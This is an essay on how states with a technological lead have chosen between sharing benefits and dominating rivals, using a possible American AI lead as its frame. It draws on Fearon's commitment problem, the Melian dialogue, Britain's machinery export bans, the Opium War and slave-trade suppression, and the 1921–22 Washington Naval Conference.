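# How technological leaders use their advantages: sharing benefits or dominating rivals

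## What a leader can do with a lead, and why its promises are doubted

A technological lead is an advantage in a technology that changes what one state can do to or for other states. Analysts measure leads in time, quality or quantity. A rival may be three years behind, build worse ships, or build equally good ships but have only a tenth as many. Some states with large leads have given equipment away or opened their markets, some have signed treaties that limited their own actions, and others have sent gunboats to coerce other states.

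The United States may soon face a choice of this kind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the possibility that American companies build AI systems that are better than people at most or all mental work, well before anyone else does. Officials in Washington would then have to decide what to do with the advantage. One option is benefit sharing, giving other states access to a technology, its products or the wealth it creates. Washington could share the systems themselves, medicines designed with them, or compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) needed to train and run AI models. Officials could also propose to Beijing limits that bind both countries. Or they could use the systems to get their way, through new weapons, cyber-attacks or influence operations. The most extreme outcome would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for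 its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so, though specialists dispute whether AI could ever provide one.

Domination means using superior power to impose terms that the weaker party would refuse if it could. It need not involve violence. A country that sells freely today may later threaten to cut off its buyers if it controls a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny others access. Restraint is a stronger party's choice not to take what it could. Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, for a decision not to threaten other countries' survival. A leader could meet that definition and still bully its neighbours over trade, so the wider sense is more useful for history.

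A leader usually hopes to bargain from a position of strength, where failure to agree would hurt the other side more, but it can misjudge whether it is in one. In 1903 Russia made no real concession to Japan over Korea and Manchuria, because the Tsar and his advisers thought Japan too weak to dare attack. Japan attacked the next year and won. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that Japan's chief of staff put its odds of winning at about even, and that Japan had far better intelligence than Russia did. Japan could not have used that knowledge to change Russian minds, because the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

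A state may share benefits with one country, bargain with another and dominate a third, all at the same time. After 1989 the United States was a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the main rules under which other states deal with one another. Over the next two decades or so, it signed treaties with Moscow that cut both sides' nuclear arsenals, and it helped to bring China into the world economy. It also fought six wars against minor powers, by the political scientist John Mearsheimer's count (*Can China Rise Peacefully?*). Whether the United States was "restrained" therefore depends on which country it was dealing with.

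### Taking what one can, or being able to afford not to

The older expectation is that strong states take what they can. Its classic text is the Melian dialogue in Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, an account of the long war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. In 416 BC Athens, which commanded the sea, sent 38 ships, eight of them from allies, and some 3,400 soldiers against Melos, a small island colonized by Sparta. The Melians had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land.

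Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys to offer Melos its territory if it became a tribute-paying ally. The envoys refused to argue about justice, which they thought a matter for equals, since "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". So the Melians appealed to Athens' interest. They argued that Athens might itself need to appeal to fairness one day, and that an attack on Melos would convince every remaining neutral that its own turn was coming. Thucydides has the envoys answer that neutrals on the mainland worried them little, but that leaving an island free would make Athens' own subjects think it weak. Melos refused the offer and surrendered after a siege. According to Thucydides, the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred colonists to live there.

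Thucydides gives the line about the strong and the weak to Athenian envoys in the middle of an argument, though people often quote it as his own law of politics. Earlier in the book, other Athenians, speaking at Sparta, admit that they held on to their empire out of fear, honour and interest, and then ask for credit for being more just than their position required. They, at least, thought a strong state had some room to choose.

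Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism rests on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to attack, no state can be certain what another intends, states put survival before other goals, and they pursue it more or less rationally. He concludes that great powers try to gain as much of the world's power as they can, which in practice means dominating their own region and stopping any rival from dominating another. The assumption about intentions gives the most reason to doubt promises. Even if a government's present aims are plain, almost nobody can know who will run the country in five years, or what they will want.

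In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) still calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system of states. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) similarly concludes that mutual fear almost invariably leads great powers to compete for the means to security. Other realists accept much of Mearsheimer's starting point but reject his conclusion. *The Best Defense*, a review of his main book in The National Interest, explains that "defensive" realists expect states to stop gathering power once they feel reasonably secure, while "offensive" realists expect them to keep seeking power until they achieve hegemony. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praises the theory as a major advance but finds its pessimism not fully justified. The theory does seem to have a gap. Uncertainty about what others intend is a reason to want a margin of safety, but it does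 not follow that more power always brings more safety, because seizing power alarms everyone else, as the Melians argued.

Mearsheimer's own account of history is hard to reconcile with the idea that states cannot help competing. According to a summary of his 2026 article in the magazine India's World, he holds that American engagement helped China grow rich, and that China had turned that wealth into military power and become a great power by about 2017. So the United States, then the strongest state, helped its main competitor rise when its own lead was greatest. A defender of the theory could reply that a state with no serious rival is under less pressure to compete. That is probably right, but it implies that a state with a big enough lead can choose whether to compete.

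A large lead may also make a state more generous, because it has more to give and a mistake will not destroy it. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) argues that a wider gap in power after a major war leaves the winner better able to accept limits on its power in exchange for other states' lasting agreement. Wertheim, in *Price of Primacy*, thinks the United States had this opportunity after the Cold War and could have led from security and goodwill, but instead prioritized military threats and methods. A leader without rivals also has less to fear from being brutal, so the size of its lead does not by itself determine whether it will be generous.

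### The commitment problem

Other states may doubt a leader's promises even if it sincerely means to be generous. Fearon's work on war helps explain why. Fighting destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement a war would end in. Some bargain that both prefer to war should therefore nearly always exist. One reason states sometimes fail to reach it, Fearon argues, is that they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, as Japan did in 1904. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. That side cannot make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to think its maker will keep.

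In a simple example, two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 10 in the fighting. At present each would win half the time, so war is worth 50 minus 10, or 40, to each. One of them, the leader, is about to gain a technology that will let it win 90% of wars. War will then be worth 80 to the leader and nothing to the rival.

| | War is worth, to the leader | War is worth, to the rival | The rival's share in a peaceful deal |
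|---|---|---|---|
| Now (each wins half) | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Later (leader wins 90%) | 80 | 0 | 0 to 20 |

The last column follows from the other two because neither side accepts less in peace than it could expect from war. After the shift, the leader insists on at least 80, and the rival can get at most 20. Where the deal falls within that range depends on who makes the offers. Fearon lets the rising state make them, and it offers the declining state only its war value, here 0. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers, so it can keep the full 20.

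Suppose the leader promises, before it pulls ahead, that the rival will always have 45. Both should be glad to accept, since the rival would get 45 and the leader 55, while war now would bring each of them 40. But once ahead, the leader can expect 80 from fighting and has no reason to settle for 55. The rival can foresee this, so it compares 40 from war today with at most 20 later, and may decide to fight today. This is preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. It can happen even though neither side is greedy or misinformed and both would prefer the deal at 45.

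Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace creates. Here the leader's war value rises by 40, from 40 to 80, while avoiding war saves only 20, the sum of the two sides' losses. Peace could survive a smaller shift. If the leader were going to win 70% of later wars, it would insist on 60, and the rival could still hope for 40, as much as it could get by fighting now. Peace can also hold if war is more destructive. Once each side would lose more than 20 by fighting, the surplus is large enough to allow a settlement even if the leader's chance of winning later rises to 90%. This is somewhat reassuring for states with nuclear weapons, although a government that expects to lose everything may not weigh its losses this way.

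Concessions made in advance, while the leader is still weak, may not be enough to prevent war. Powell's analysis covers this case because his states divide a new pie in every period. Suppose two states divide 100 every year, and a war would settle the division for good, with each side losing 10 a year. The leader can offer at most the whole 100 in the first year, and no promise above 20 a year is believable after that. Over four years, the rival would collect 160 whether it accepted this deal or fought at the start. Over five, it would collect 180 from the deal and 200 from fighting. A rival that looks more than four years ahead therefore prefers war to the leader's most generous believable offer.

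In Fearon's account, a declining state starts a preventive war because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", rather than because it expects an attack, as is commonly assumed. His main illustration is 1914, when German leaders watched Russia's army grow. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might well have liked to promise moderation there, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon doubts that preventive reasoning alone caused the war, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk it.

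In his other case, one state was already stronger. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. If the islands really were all he wanted (he had just taken much more from the Baltic states), then his inability to promise restraint credibly hurt the stronger side too, by leading to a war he would have preferred to avoid.

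The danger is greatest before the lead is complete. In the example, a rival that waits until the leader can win 90% of wars gains nothing by attacking, and has to take what it can get. So a leader that wants to avoid preventive war has to convince its rival early that it will keep its promises once it is much stronger. Fearon mentions that the rising state could instead limit its own strength or hand some of it over. European governments once did something like this, called "compensation", when a state that gained territory allowed others to gain as well. In the example, a leader that could reliably hold itself to winning 70% of wars would not need to promise to treat its rival well later.

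A leader can instead try to change what its rival believes about its intentions. It can do this with a costly signal, an action that shows its intentions because a state with other intentions would not accept the sacrifice involved. Patell and Guest see a problem with this when the prize is very large. An aggressive state might make the sacrifice, wait until it was far ahead, and then do as it liked. A sincere state might later change its mind or come under a new government.

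### When the rival is unsure

So far the rival has been certain that the shift is coming, but real governments rarely are. Suppose the two states would split the 100 evenly without a shift, and that after one the rival would end up with 10, the middle of its range. If the rival puts the chance of a shift at one in four, waiting is worth three-quarters of 50 plus a quarter of 10, which is 40, the same as it would get by fighting now. If it thinks the chance is lower, it does better to wait.

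A leader also needs less trust if its rival doubts that the shift will happen. If the shift is certain, the rival must be about 86% confident that the leader will keep its promise of 45 before waiting beats fighting. If the shift has a 50% chance of happening, 57% confidence is enough. Patell and Guest make this point about AI without the arithmetic. Other governments may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up in time. Given those doubts, even modest reassurance might keep them from attacking. American officials who boast of coming dominance therefore remove some of the doubt that makes modest reassurance enough.

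Uncertainty can still lead to war, because a rival acts on the shift in power it expects. Fear of a technology that never arrives can start a war, just as the technology itself could. Uncertainty can also end, and Powell uses the 1930s to show the danger when it does. For years British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. After he took what remained of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly sure that he wanted more than they were willing to give, and that knowledge brought war closer.

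### What to ask of each case

The first things to establish about any historical leader are how large its lead was and how long people at the time expected it to last. Their expectations matter more than how long the lead actually lasted. A government that thinks its advantage will be gone in five years has a reason to use it quickly, or to sign a treaty while it still has something to trade, and its rivals have a reason to wait.

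Whether a leader has shown restraint also depends on whether the weaker party could hurt it. Sparta could hurt Athens, but Melos could not. A state that is courteous to those who can hit back and harsh to those who cannot is being prudent, and has not yet shown restraint. Similarly, if a leader gave away a machine it was about to replace, or accepted a limit it had no plans to exceed, other governments learned very little because the leader gave up very little.

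It is hardest to establish why a leader held back. It may have feared retaliation, run short of money, or faced voters, courts or allies who would not accept more. Some of the people in charge may have thought it wrong to go further. Usually several of these reasons were present together, and the records seldom separate them. It is still worth trying to separate them, because a larger lead would weaken the fear of retaliation but might not weaken moral objections.

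The best-known cases are also a skewed sample. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, his count leaves out the occasions when power shifted and nobody attacked. Ikenberry studies settlements after major wars, when a winner is unusually free to rewrite the rules. Historians have less to describe when a strong state leaves a weak neighbour alone for a century, and people defending a policy choose the episodes that support it. Adding up the famous cases therefore cannot show how often leaders are generous or cruel. A single well-documented case can still show how a lead affected the people who held it, and one clear exception is enough to disprove a claim about what leaders always do.

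## Industrial Britain: free trade, the Opium War and the suppression of the slave trade

In August 1843 Britain had the strongest navy in the world and a long lead in steam power and textile machinery. That month the House of Commons had three bills before it that affected foreigners in very different ways. One ended the last bans on exporting machinery. Another concerned British subjects in China, where Britain had just won a war that began over smuggled opium. Hansard, the printed record of Parliament, lists both under 11 August. It also records that on 22 August the Commons passed the third, a bill to suppress the slave trade, despite petitions against it from African merchants and a Brazilian company.

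### Keeping the machines at home

For nearly 150 years Parliament had used the law to protect that lead. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machines or letting skilled workers emigrate. Besides textiles, they covered metalworking, glass, pottery, clocks and mining. From 1749 it was a crime to entice a workman of any trade abroad, and under an Irish law of 1785 anyone who recruited a textile worker risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. The first act, on machines for knitting stockings, called the craft a "mystery". William Gladstone, the future prime minister, moved the repeal in 1843. He thought the word captured the original idea that Britain could keep machine-making secret.

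Americans needed British mechanics as well as British machines, because much of the necessary knowledge was not written down. In 1783 a spinning mule, then an advanced cotton-spinning machine, reached Philadelphia, but a local builder failed to assemble it. In 1788 Pennsylvania voted £100 to a textile mechanic named John Hague. Samuel Slater read about the reward in a newspaper, left Derbyshire and took what he knew to Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell of Boston obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11. The law also relied on oaths, which some emigrants took lightly. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes a letter home from Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, who told customs officers in Boston that an oath is made by the man who imposes it, not the man who takes it "for convenience".

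From 1824 Parliament let artisans emigrate and take their knowledge with them, but it still restricted exports of machinery. Manufacturers could ship steam engines freely. They needed a licence to export the machines that prepared cotton or wool for spinning, and could not legally export many of the machines used in the later stages. In 1841 Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, told the Commons that exporters were evading these controls. According to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, smugglers charged a premium of 25% to get the equipment of a whole cotton mill out of the country. One exporter had shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters", a farm tool, and boasted about it. Another, when the Board of Trade refused him a licence, replied that his machine would leave within 24 hours anyway.

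Customs officers seldom caught more than part of a machine, and since nobody else wanted the parts, the owner could buy them back for almost nothing and export them. According to Hansard, a peer told the Lords that one witness had claimed he could get Edinburgh Castle out of the country. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post, notes that smugglers could even insure against discovery, and contrasts this with the trouble many foreign firms now take to obey American export controls.

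The ban did make machinery more expensive abroad. Gladstone estimated, in a speech reported in Hansard, that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50% more than British ones, when they depended on smugglers. By 1843 they paid 20 to 30% more, because Belgian and other builders had begun to supply them. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and an average of £146,000 a year over the latest five years. Machines were also a small part of the cost of cloth. On Gladstone's figures, repeal would make foreign goods at most half a percent cheaper, so the ban gave British mill owners very little advantage while British machine makers lost sales in a growing market. In Zurich, where buyers could now get some British cotton machines legally, local firms had reportedly stopped making their own.

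This was at most a weak form of benefit sharing. Foreign spinners gained access to better machines, but the government was giving up a restriction that its own customs officers had described as unworkable since 1824, and it hoped to win back business from the Belgians. Gladstone said the question was "whether this country should not have the machine making of the ...". Not everyone in Britain agreed that the secret was lost. Nottingham manufacturers had petitioned to keep the ban in 1825, and Philips admitted that he had long shared their fears. The committee that examined the ban in 1841 chose complete repeal over a vaguer proposal by six votes to five.

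### The war over opium

Gladstone had already spoken about a harsher use of Britain's advantages, the Opium War. China allowed Western merchants to trade only at Canton and only with the Cohong, a licensed group of Chinese firms. It also banned opium, but British merchants smuggled in very large quantities from India, where the trade brought the government a great deal of revenue. In March 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, confined about 200 foreigners at Canton until Charles Elliot, the British superintendent of trade, agreed to surrender their opium. After Lin destroyed it, Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, sent a fleet.

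The opposition moved to censure the government in April 1840. In Hansard's *War with China Adjourned Debate*, Gladstone said that he had never read of "a war more unjust in its origin". Ministers argued that Britain could not be expected to police the Chinese coast. Gladstone replied that it did not need to, because the opium came from British ports in India and the government could stop the ships from sailing. He also doubted that Lin had confined even five innocent people with the guilty. When one merchant proposed a pledge to give up opium in 1838, the Canton press answered that nobody could sign it because every trading house had some interest in the drug.

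Palmerston's defence, also in Hansard, was partly practical. He said the Commons would have laughed at a request for money to stop smuggling in China, and the merchants would have raised the American flag and ignored British cruisers. He added that if India stopped growing opium, Turkey or Persia would grow it instead. He also read out a letter from London firms in the China trade, which warned that the trade could not continue safely unless the government acted firmly. Sir James Graham, who had moved the censure, was suspicious of the firms' advice because unpaid bills connected with opium had reached £2 million in London.

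The government survived by 271 votes to 262, so it would have lost if five members had changed sides. A defeat would probably not have stopped the war, though it might have changed Britain's demands. Graham's motion condemned ministers for lack of foresight but did not challenge the expedition. Even Gladstone accepted that a fleet had to go, arguing that Britain had put itself so badly in the wrong that it could no longer get fair terms without showing force.

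Steam had made those demands much easier to enforce. Sailing warships could blockade the coast, but they were of limited use in shallow, winding rivers. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer launched in 1839 for the East India Company, was 184 feet long, needed only six feet of water and carried two heavy guns that could swivel. In March 1841 she joined a small force that went from Macao towards Canton by an inner channel the Chinese had believed foreigners could not navigate. Over three days the British captured six forts and 105 guns and destroyed nine junks, with only three of their own men wounded. That May, according to the *History of the Indian Navy. (1613-1863)*, the *Nemesis* and another steamer, the *Atalanta*, towed in the boats carrying the two columns that attacked Canton. By August 1842 British forces were at Nanking and on the Grand Canal, the inland waterway that carried grain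 to the capital.

The prospect of such easy victories may have tempted ministers to use force. One government supporter told the Commons that he did not expect a war, because the Chinese would give way once they saw the fleet. Palmerston hoped for the same. An opposition MP, Thesiger, warned that Britain knew almost nothing about China's resources and might lose. He underestimated Britain's chances, but nobody in London could have been sure of that in 1840.

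The emperor's envoys signed the treaty aboard a British warship. Its terms, in USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*, went well beyond the quarrel over opium:

- Britain received Hong Kong in perpetuity.
- British merchants could live and trade at five ports (Canton, Amoy, Foochow, Ningpo and Shanghai) and deal with anyone they liked, which ended the Cohong's monopoly.
- China promised a "fair and regular" tariff at those ports.
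- China would pay 21 million dollars by the end of 1845: 6 million for the opium, 3 million for debts that Cohong merchants owed, and 12 million for the cost of the British expedition.

The treaty mentions opium only to make China pay for it, and it neither legalized nor abolished the trade. During the debate, the member who expected no war had assured the House that Britain wanted reparation and "sought not conquest", but the treaty's fixed tariff and additional ports were not reparation. American merchants at Canton had asked Congress for both in a petition that Palmerston read aloud as evidence that other foreigners shared Britain's grievances.

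Britain also did not have to trust China to pay, because it held the islands of Chusan and Koolangsoo and returned them only after the money arrived. China had no comparable leverage over Britain. By August 1843, The Spectator was reporting complaints that the British budget had run a large deficit despite £511,406 of "Chinese money".

### Stopping other countries' slave ships

The British government fought the Opium War over smugglers' losses, but it also spent money and lives suppressing the slave trade, in which its own subjects had led the world. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in British colonies from 1833. For sixty years Britain also tried to make other countries stop trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining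 Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history and put the losses at 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work against the trade | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
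| The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%, but they match the total if exports to West Africa are left out, presumably because the row for goods sold to slave traders already includes them. The campaign against other countries' slavers accounts for only 0.05%, about a fifth of the share of income that rich countries gave in untied development aid in the late twentieth century. Nearly all the rest is money that Britons stopped making from slavery, or paid because they had stopped. Giving up those profits was a real sacrifice, and Britain's rivals gained from it, since Britain's share of world sugar fell to 15% by 1850. But it is odd to count the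 lost proceeds of slave trading as generosity towards foreigners. About 5,000 Britons also died in the effort to suppress the trade, mostly of disease off or in West Africa.

Britain tolerated resistance from strong countries but coerced weak ones. Under the law of the sea, its navy could not stop a foreign merchant ship in peacetime without that country's consent, so slavers changed flags to avoid searches. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but French anger at British boarding parties grew until Britain had to suspend the arrangement in 1845. The United States did almost nothing to keep slavers from using its flag until 1862, and a dispute in 1841 produced a war scare. But Britain began searching Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839 and Brazilian ships without Brazil's in 1845, and in 1850 it fought what Kaufmann and Pape call a short war against Brazil. Brazil then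 enforced its ban on slave imports. Cuba, a Spanish colony, did the same in 1867, also under British coercion.

Palmerston was foreign secretary when Britain began searching Portuguese ships to suppress the slave trade. A year later he told the Commons that Britain could not stop opium smugglers because they would hide behind a foreign flag. Slave traders also used foreign flags, but he tried to overcome that obstacle only in the slave trade. In 1845 William Hutt reversed the roles, asking the Commons how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships chased and burned British vessels "engaged in smuggling".

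Coercion in a good cause still fits the definition of domination, since Brazil's government would have refused the terms if it could. That does not make it wrong, because the people in the ships' holds had far more at stake than the governments whose flags the ships flew. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. The campaign also produced law. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a network of treaties, reaching from the Americas to East Africa, built on the idea of enforcing a humanitarian rule by military means if necessary. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* draws a more cautious lesson from the case, that liberals should use force sparingly.

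Some Americans who want a lead in AI believe that a dominant technology spreads its owner's values, and they cite industrial Britain, whose steam engines and looms supposedly spread British law and ideas. Drexel (2026) describes this belief in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, but doubts that either the United States or China will gain such a lead. The history of the slave trade also gives the theory little support. Although Britain had the engines, the looms and the navy, traders still shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic every decade from 1811 to 1850.

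### Was free trade a gift?

Victorian free traders said that open markets enriched everybody. In 1846 Britain began removing its tariffs on foreign grain without demanding anything in return. This was close to pure benefit sharing, although it was also meant to help British consumers. The same year, Britain equalised its duties on sugar, ending the protection of sugar grown by free labour. That protection had cost consumers £5 million or more a year. Ending it gave planters in Cuba and Brazil, who still used slaves, a better market in Britain while the British navy hunted the slave ships that supplied them.

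*The Imperialism of Free Trade*, a 1953 article by the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, attacked the idea that mid-Victorian Britain was indifferent to empire. It argued that judging British power by the colonies on the map was like judging an iceberg by the part above water. On this view, free trade was a cheaper way of getting what other empires got by conquest. Governments preferred informal control, through commercial treaties and friendly local elites, and annexed territory when that failed. Between 1841 and 1851 alone, a supposedly anti-imperial period, Britain acquired New Zealand, Natal, Sind, the Punjab and Hong Kong.

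Oliver MacDonagh replied in 1962 that the argument confused free traders with the governments they opposed. Richard Cobden, the movement's best-known leader, spent much of his career denouncing gunboats and annexations. In 1857 the Commons passed his motion against Palmerston's second war with China. Palmerston called an election and won, and Cobden lost his seat. MacDonagh was right about Cobden, but the episode also shows that Palmerston was the one making policy.

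D. C. M. Platt made a stronger objection in articles from 1968 onwards. He found that British officials were usually reluctant to intervene for merchants or investors. They asked for equal treatment and open competition, and seldom for exclusive privileges. He also thought that British trade with Latin America, one of Gallagher and Robinson's main examples, was too small before 1860 to give Britain much control there. The China settlement partly supports his view, because Americans and Frenchmen soon traded at the new ports on similar terms, which Britain would have prevented if it had wanted a monopoly.

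But treating all foreigners equally is compatible with contempt for the country where they trade, and China had not wanted its ports opened to anyone. Gallagher and Robinson therefore seem right about China, but less convincing where they treat a readiness to use force in some places as a single policy for the whole world. The useful test is whether the other country could refuse Britain's demands. China could not keep the Cohong, while France and the United States could keep their tariffs and still sell wheat to Britain.

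### Why Britain treated them differently

A country's ability to resist explains much about the methods Britain used against it. Britain negotiated with France over slave ships but seized Brazil's, and it would hardly have attacked France to collect a smuggler's debt. The ability to resist does not explain Britain's aims, however. China and Brazil were both too weak to keep the British navy out, but Britain used force against China to recover the price of opium and against Brazil to end the slave trade.

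Profit explains the repeal of the ban on machinery exports and much of the war with China, but it doesn't explain the suppression of the slave trade well. Kaufmann and Pape consider whether Britain, having given up slaves itself, just wanted to deny them to its competitors. By the late 1830s, however, cutting off the supply would mainly have raised the price of tropical goods, which hurt most Britons and helped only the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence. The effort was also an imprudent way to gain power, because it embittered relations with France. Kaufmann and Pape even connect the quarrel with France over searching ships to the Crimean War, by way of a British understanding with Russia, though the quarrel was only one step in a long series of events.

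Domestic politics best explains why Britain suppressed the slave trade. Opponents of the trade gathered about 390,000 signatures in 1791–92, nearly a fifth of the adult male population. Protestants outside the Church of England drove most of the campaign. They saw slavery as one part of a corrupt order that also oppressed them, and they feared that God would punish the nation for it. They were never a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters, often enough to decide which party governed. Kaufmann and Pape think this bargaining position mattered most. A study by Gwee and Tan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), examines the votes on ending the naval patrols and finds that members who supported the patrols did so mainly for ideological reasons. The two findings are fairly compatible, since a voting bloc can bargain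 over an issue only if its members refuse to give that issue up in exchange for something else.

Opium had many critics in 1840, but they had no movement as large as the one against slavery, and the merchants who wanted compensation were well organised. If the anti-slavery societies had campaigned as hard over China, a government with a majority of nine might have asked for much less. This is a guess, but the close vote makes it reasonable.

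Domestic politics could also delay a moral cause for years. In 1792 the Commons voted to abolish the slave trade, but the Lords set the bill aside. War with revolutionary France then persuaded conservatives that any reform might lead to revolution at home, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807. In the 1790s, traders landed 771,000 slaves in the Americas, about half of them from British ships.

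## The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22: limits proposed by the power that could build most

At the end of the First World War, Britain still had the strongest navy in the world, but the United States and Japan were building ships that would soon outclass it. Admirals measured strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers. Smaller warships could not withstand their guns, so the side with the stronger fleet of capital ships expected to decide which merchant ships and armies could cross an ocean. Osmond Brock, deputy chief of the British naval staff, thought that if the Americans had capital ships and Britain had none, "America will defeat Great Britain". The historian John Maurer quotes him in Goldstein and Maurer's essay collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

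The United States had the world's largest economy, and Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt. In 1916 Congress had authorized ten battleships and six battle cruisers to give the country a navy as strong as any other. President Woodrow Wilson hoped to use this programme to make Britain accept the League of Nations and share the leadership of the postwar world. The British Admiralty itself projected that the Americans would stay ahead in an all-out race. Japan was working towards eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, with which its planners hoped to beat any American fleet sent across the Pacific. But the American programme depended on money from Congress, where opposition to it was growing.

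Britain first tried to slow the naval race by example. After the war it cancelled three sister ships of the *Hood*, its newest and largest battle cruiser, and its ambassador in Washington was convinced that the Americans would copy modest British budgets. The Americans kept building, presumably because Wilson wanted equality with the British fleet, which was still the strongest, and British cuts only made equality cheaper to reach. By the winter of 1920–21 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, and his colleagues had reluctantly decided that Britain would have to build too.

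### Hughes's opening offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921. The delegates expected a speech of welcome, but he told them that "preparation for offensive naval war will stop now" and named the ships he wanted scrapped, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. He also proposed that nobody build capital ships for ten years. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the printed record of the session, lists the cuts.

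| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15, all under construction | 15 |
| Britain | 4, none yet begun | 19, some already scrapped |
| Japan | 7, of which 5 begun, plus 8 more planned | 10 |

The United States had the most to lose from the limits. It had spent more than $330 million on its new ships, and some were 60 to 80% complete. That money could not be recovered, so the real sacrifice was giving up ships that, for a fairly small further sum, would have been better than nearly anything in the British fleet.

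The ships that remained would give the United States, Britain and Japan strengths in the ratio 10:10:6, or 5:5:3. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985), Hughes refused to let each navy argue from its own needs because he thought those needs would never stop growing. He started from existing strength but counted unfinished ships according to how much of the work was done, which suited the United States because it had the most unfinished ships. In a telegram sent a few days later, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he said that on this measure Japan was nearer to five than six. Unfinished American ships therefore helped set the ratio, although Hughes was offering to destroy them and Congress might never have paid to finish them.

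President Warren Harding had campaigned for a big navy, and he had a plan in case Britain or Japan refused the American offer. A month before the conference he told a friendly journalist that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, wrote in his diary that he did not for a moment believe either country would accept. If they had refused, Harding could have blamed them and asked Congress for the money to finish the ships. The offer is therefore weaker evidence of generosity, but it was a better bargaining move, because a refusal would have strengthened America's otherwise doubtful threat to keep building.

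### Reading Japan's cables

Baron Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the plan in principle but wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. American war plans called for sending a fleet considerably stronger than Japan's across the Pacific, so both navies cared about small differences in strength. Under the final treaty's tonnage limits, the gap between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

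Hughes had secret help in resisting. In New York, Herbert Yardley ran a small codebreaking office, later known as the American Black Chamber, which deciphered Japanese diplomatic cables and forwarded them to Washington between a day and two weeks after they were sent. On 2 December his staff read a cable that Tokyo had sent four days earlier. It instructed the delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and the United States, and set out what they could accept:

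1. They should try for 10:7.
2. If necessary, they could fall back to 10:6.5.
3. If that failed too, they could take 10:6, provided Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers froze or reduced their fortifications in the Pacific.
4. They should avoid Hughes's original 10:6 if possible.

Yardley, a keen gambler, said that stud poker "is not a very difficult game" once you have seen the other player's hidden card. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a history from the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, likewise says that Hughes then had only to keep pressing. Markle thinks this gives the codebreakers too much credit. Hughes had chosen his ratio before the conference and never moved from it, and by 23 November the American ambassador in Tokyo was already reporting that the Japanese government would not back Kato in an extreme position. In Markle's view, the cables confirmed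 the American position without changing it. His account explains why Hughes chose 10:6, but the cables must have made it much easier to hold out for that ratio, because knowing Japan's fallback position reduced the risk that waiting would wreck the talks.

Another cable, which Kato sent to Tokyo on 1 December, may have mattered as much. He warned that if the conference failed, a naval race would follow and leave Japan with less than 60%. He had also unintentionally told the Americans that they were bargaining from strength. Hughes knew that Congress was reluctant to spend. The Japanese could learn that from American newspapers, but they could not be sure the reluctance would outlast a failed conference.

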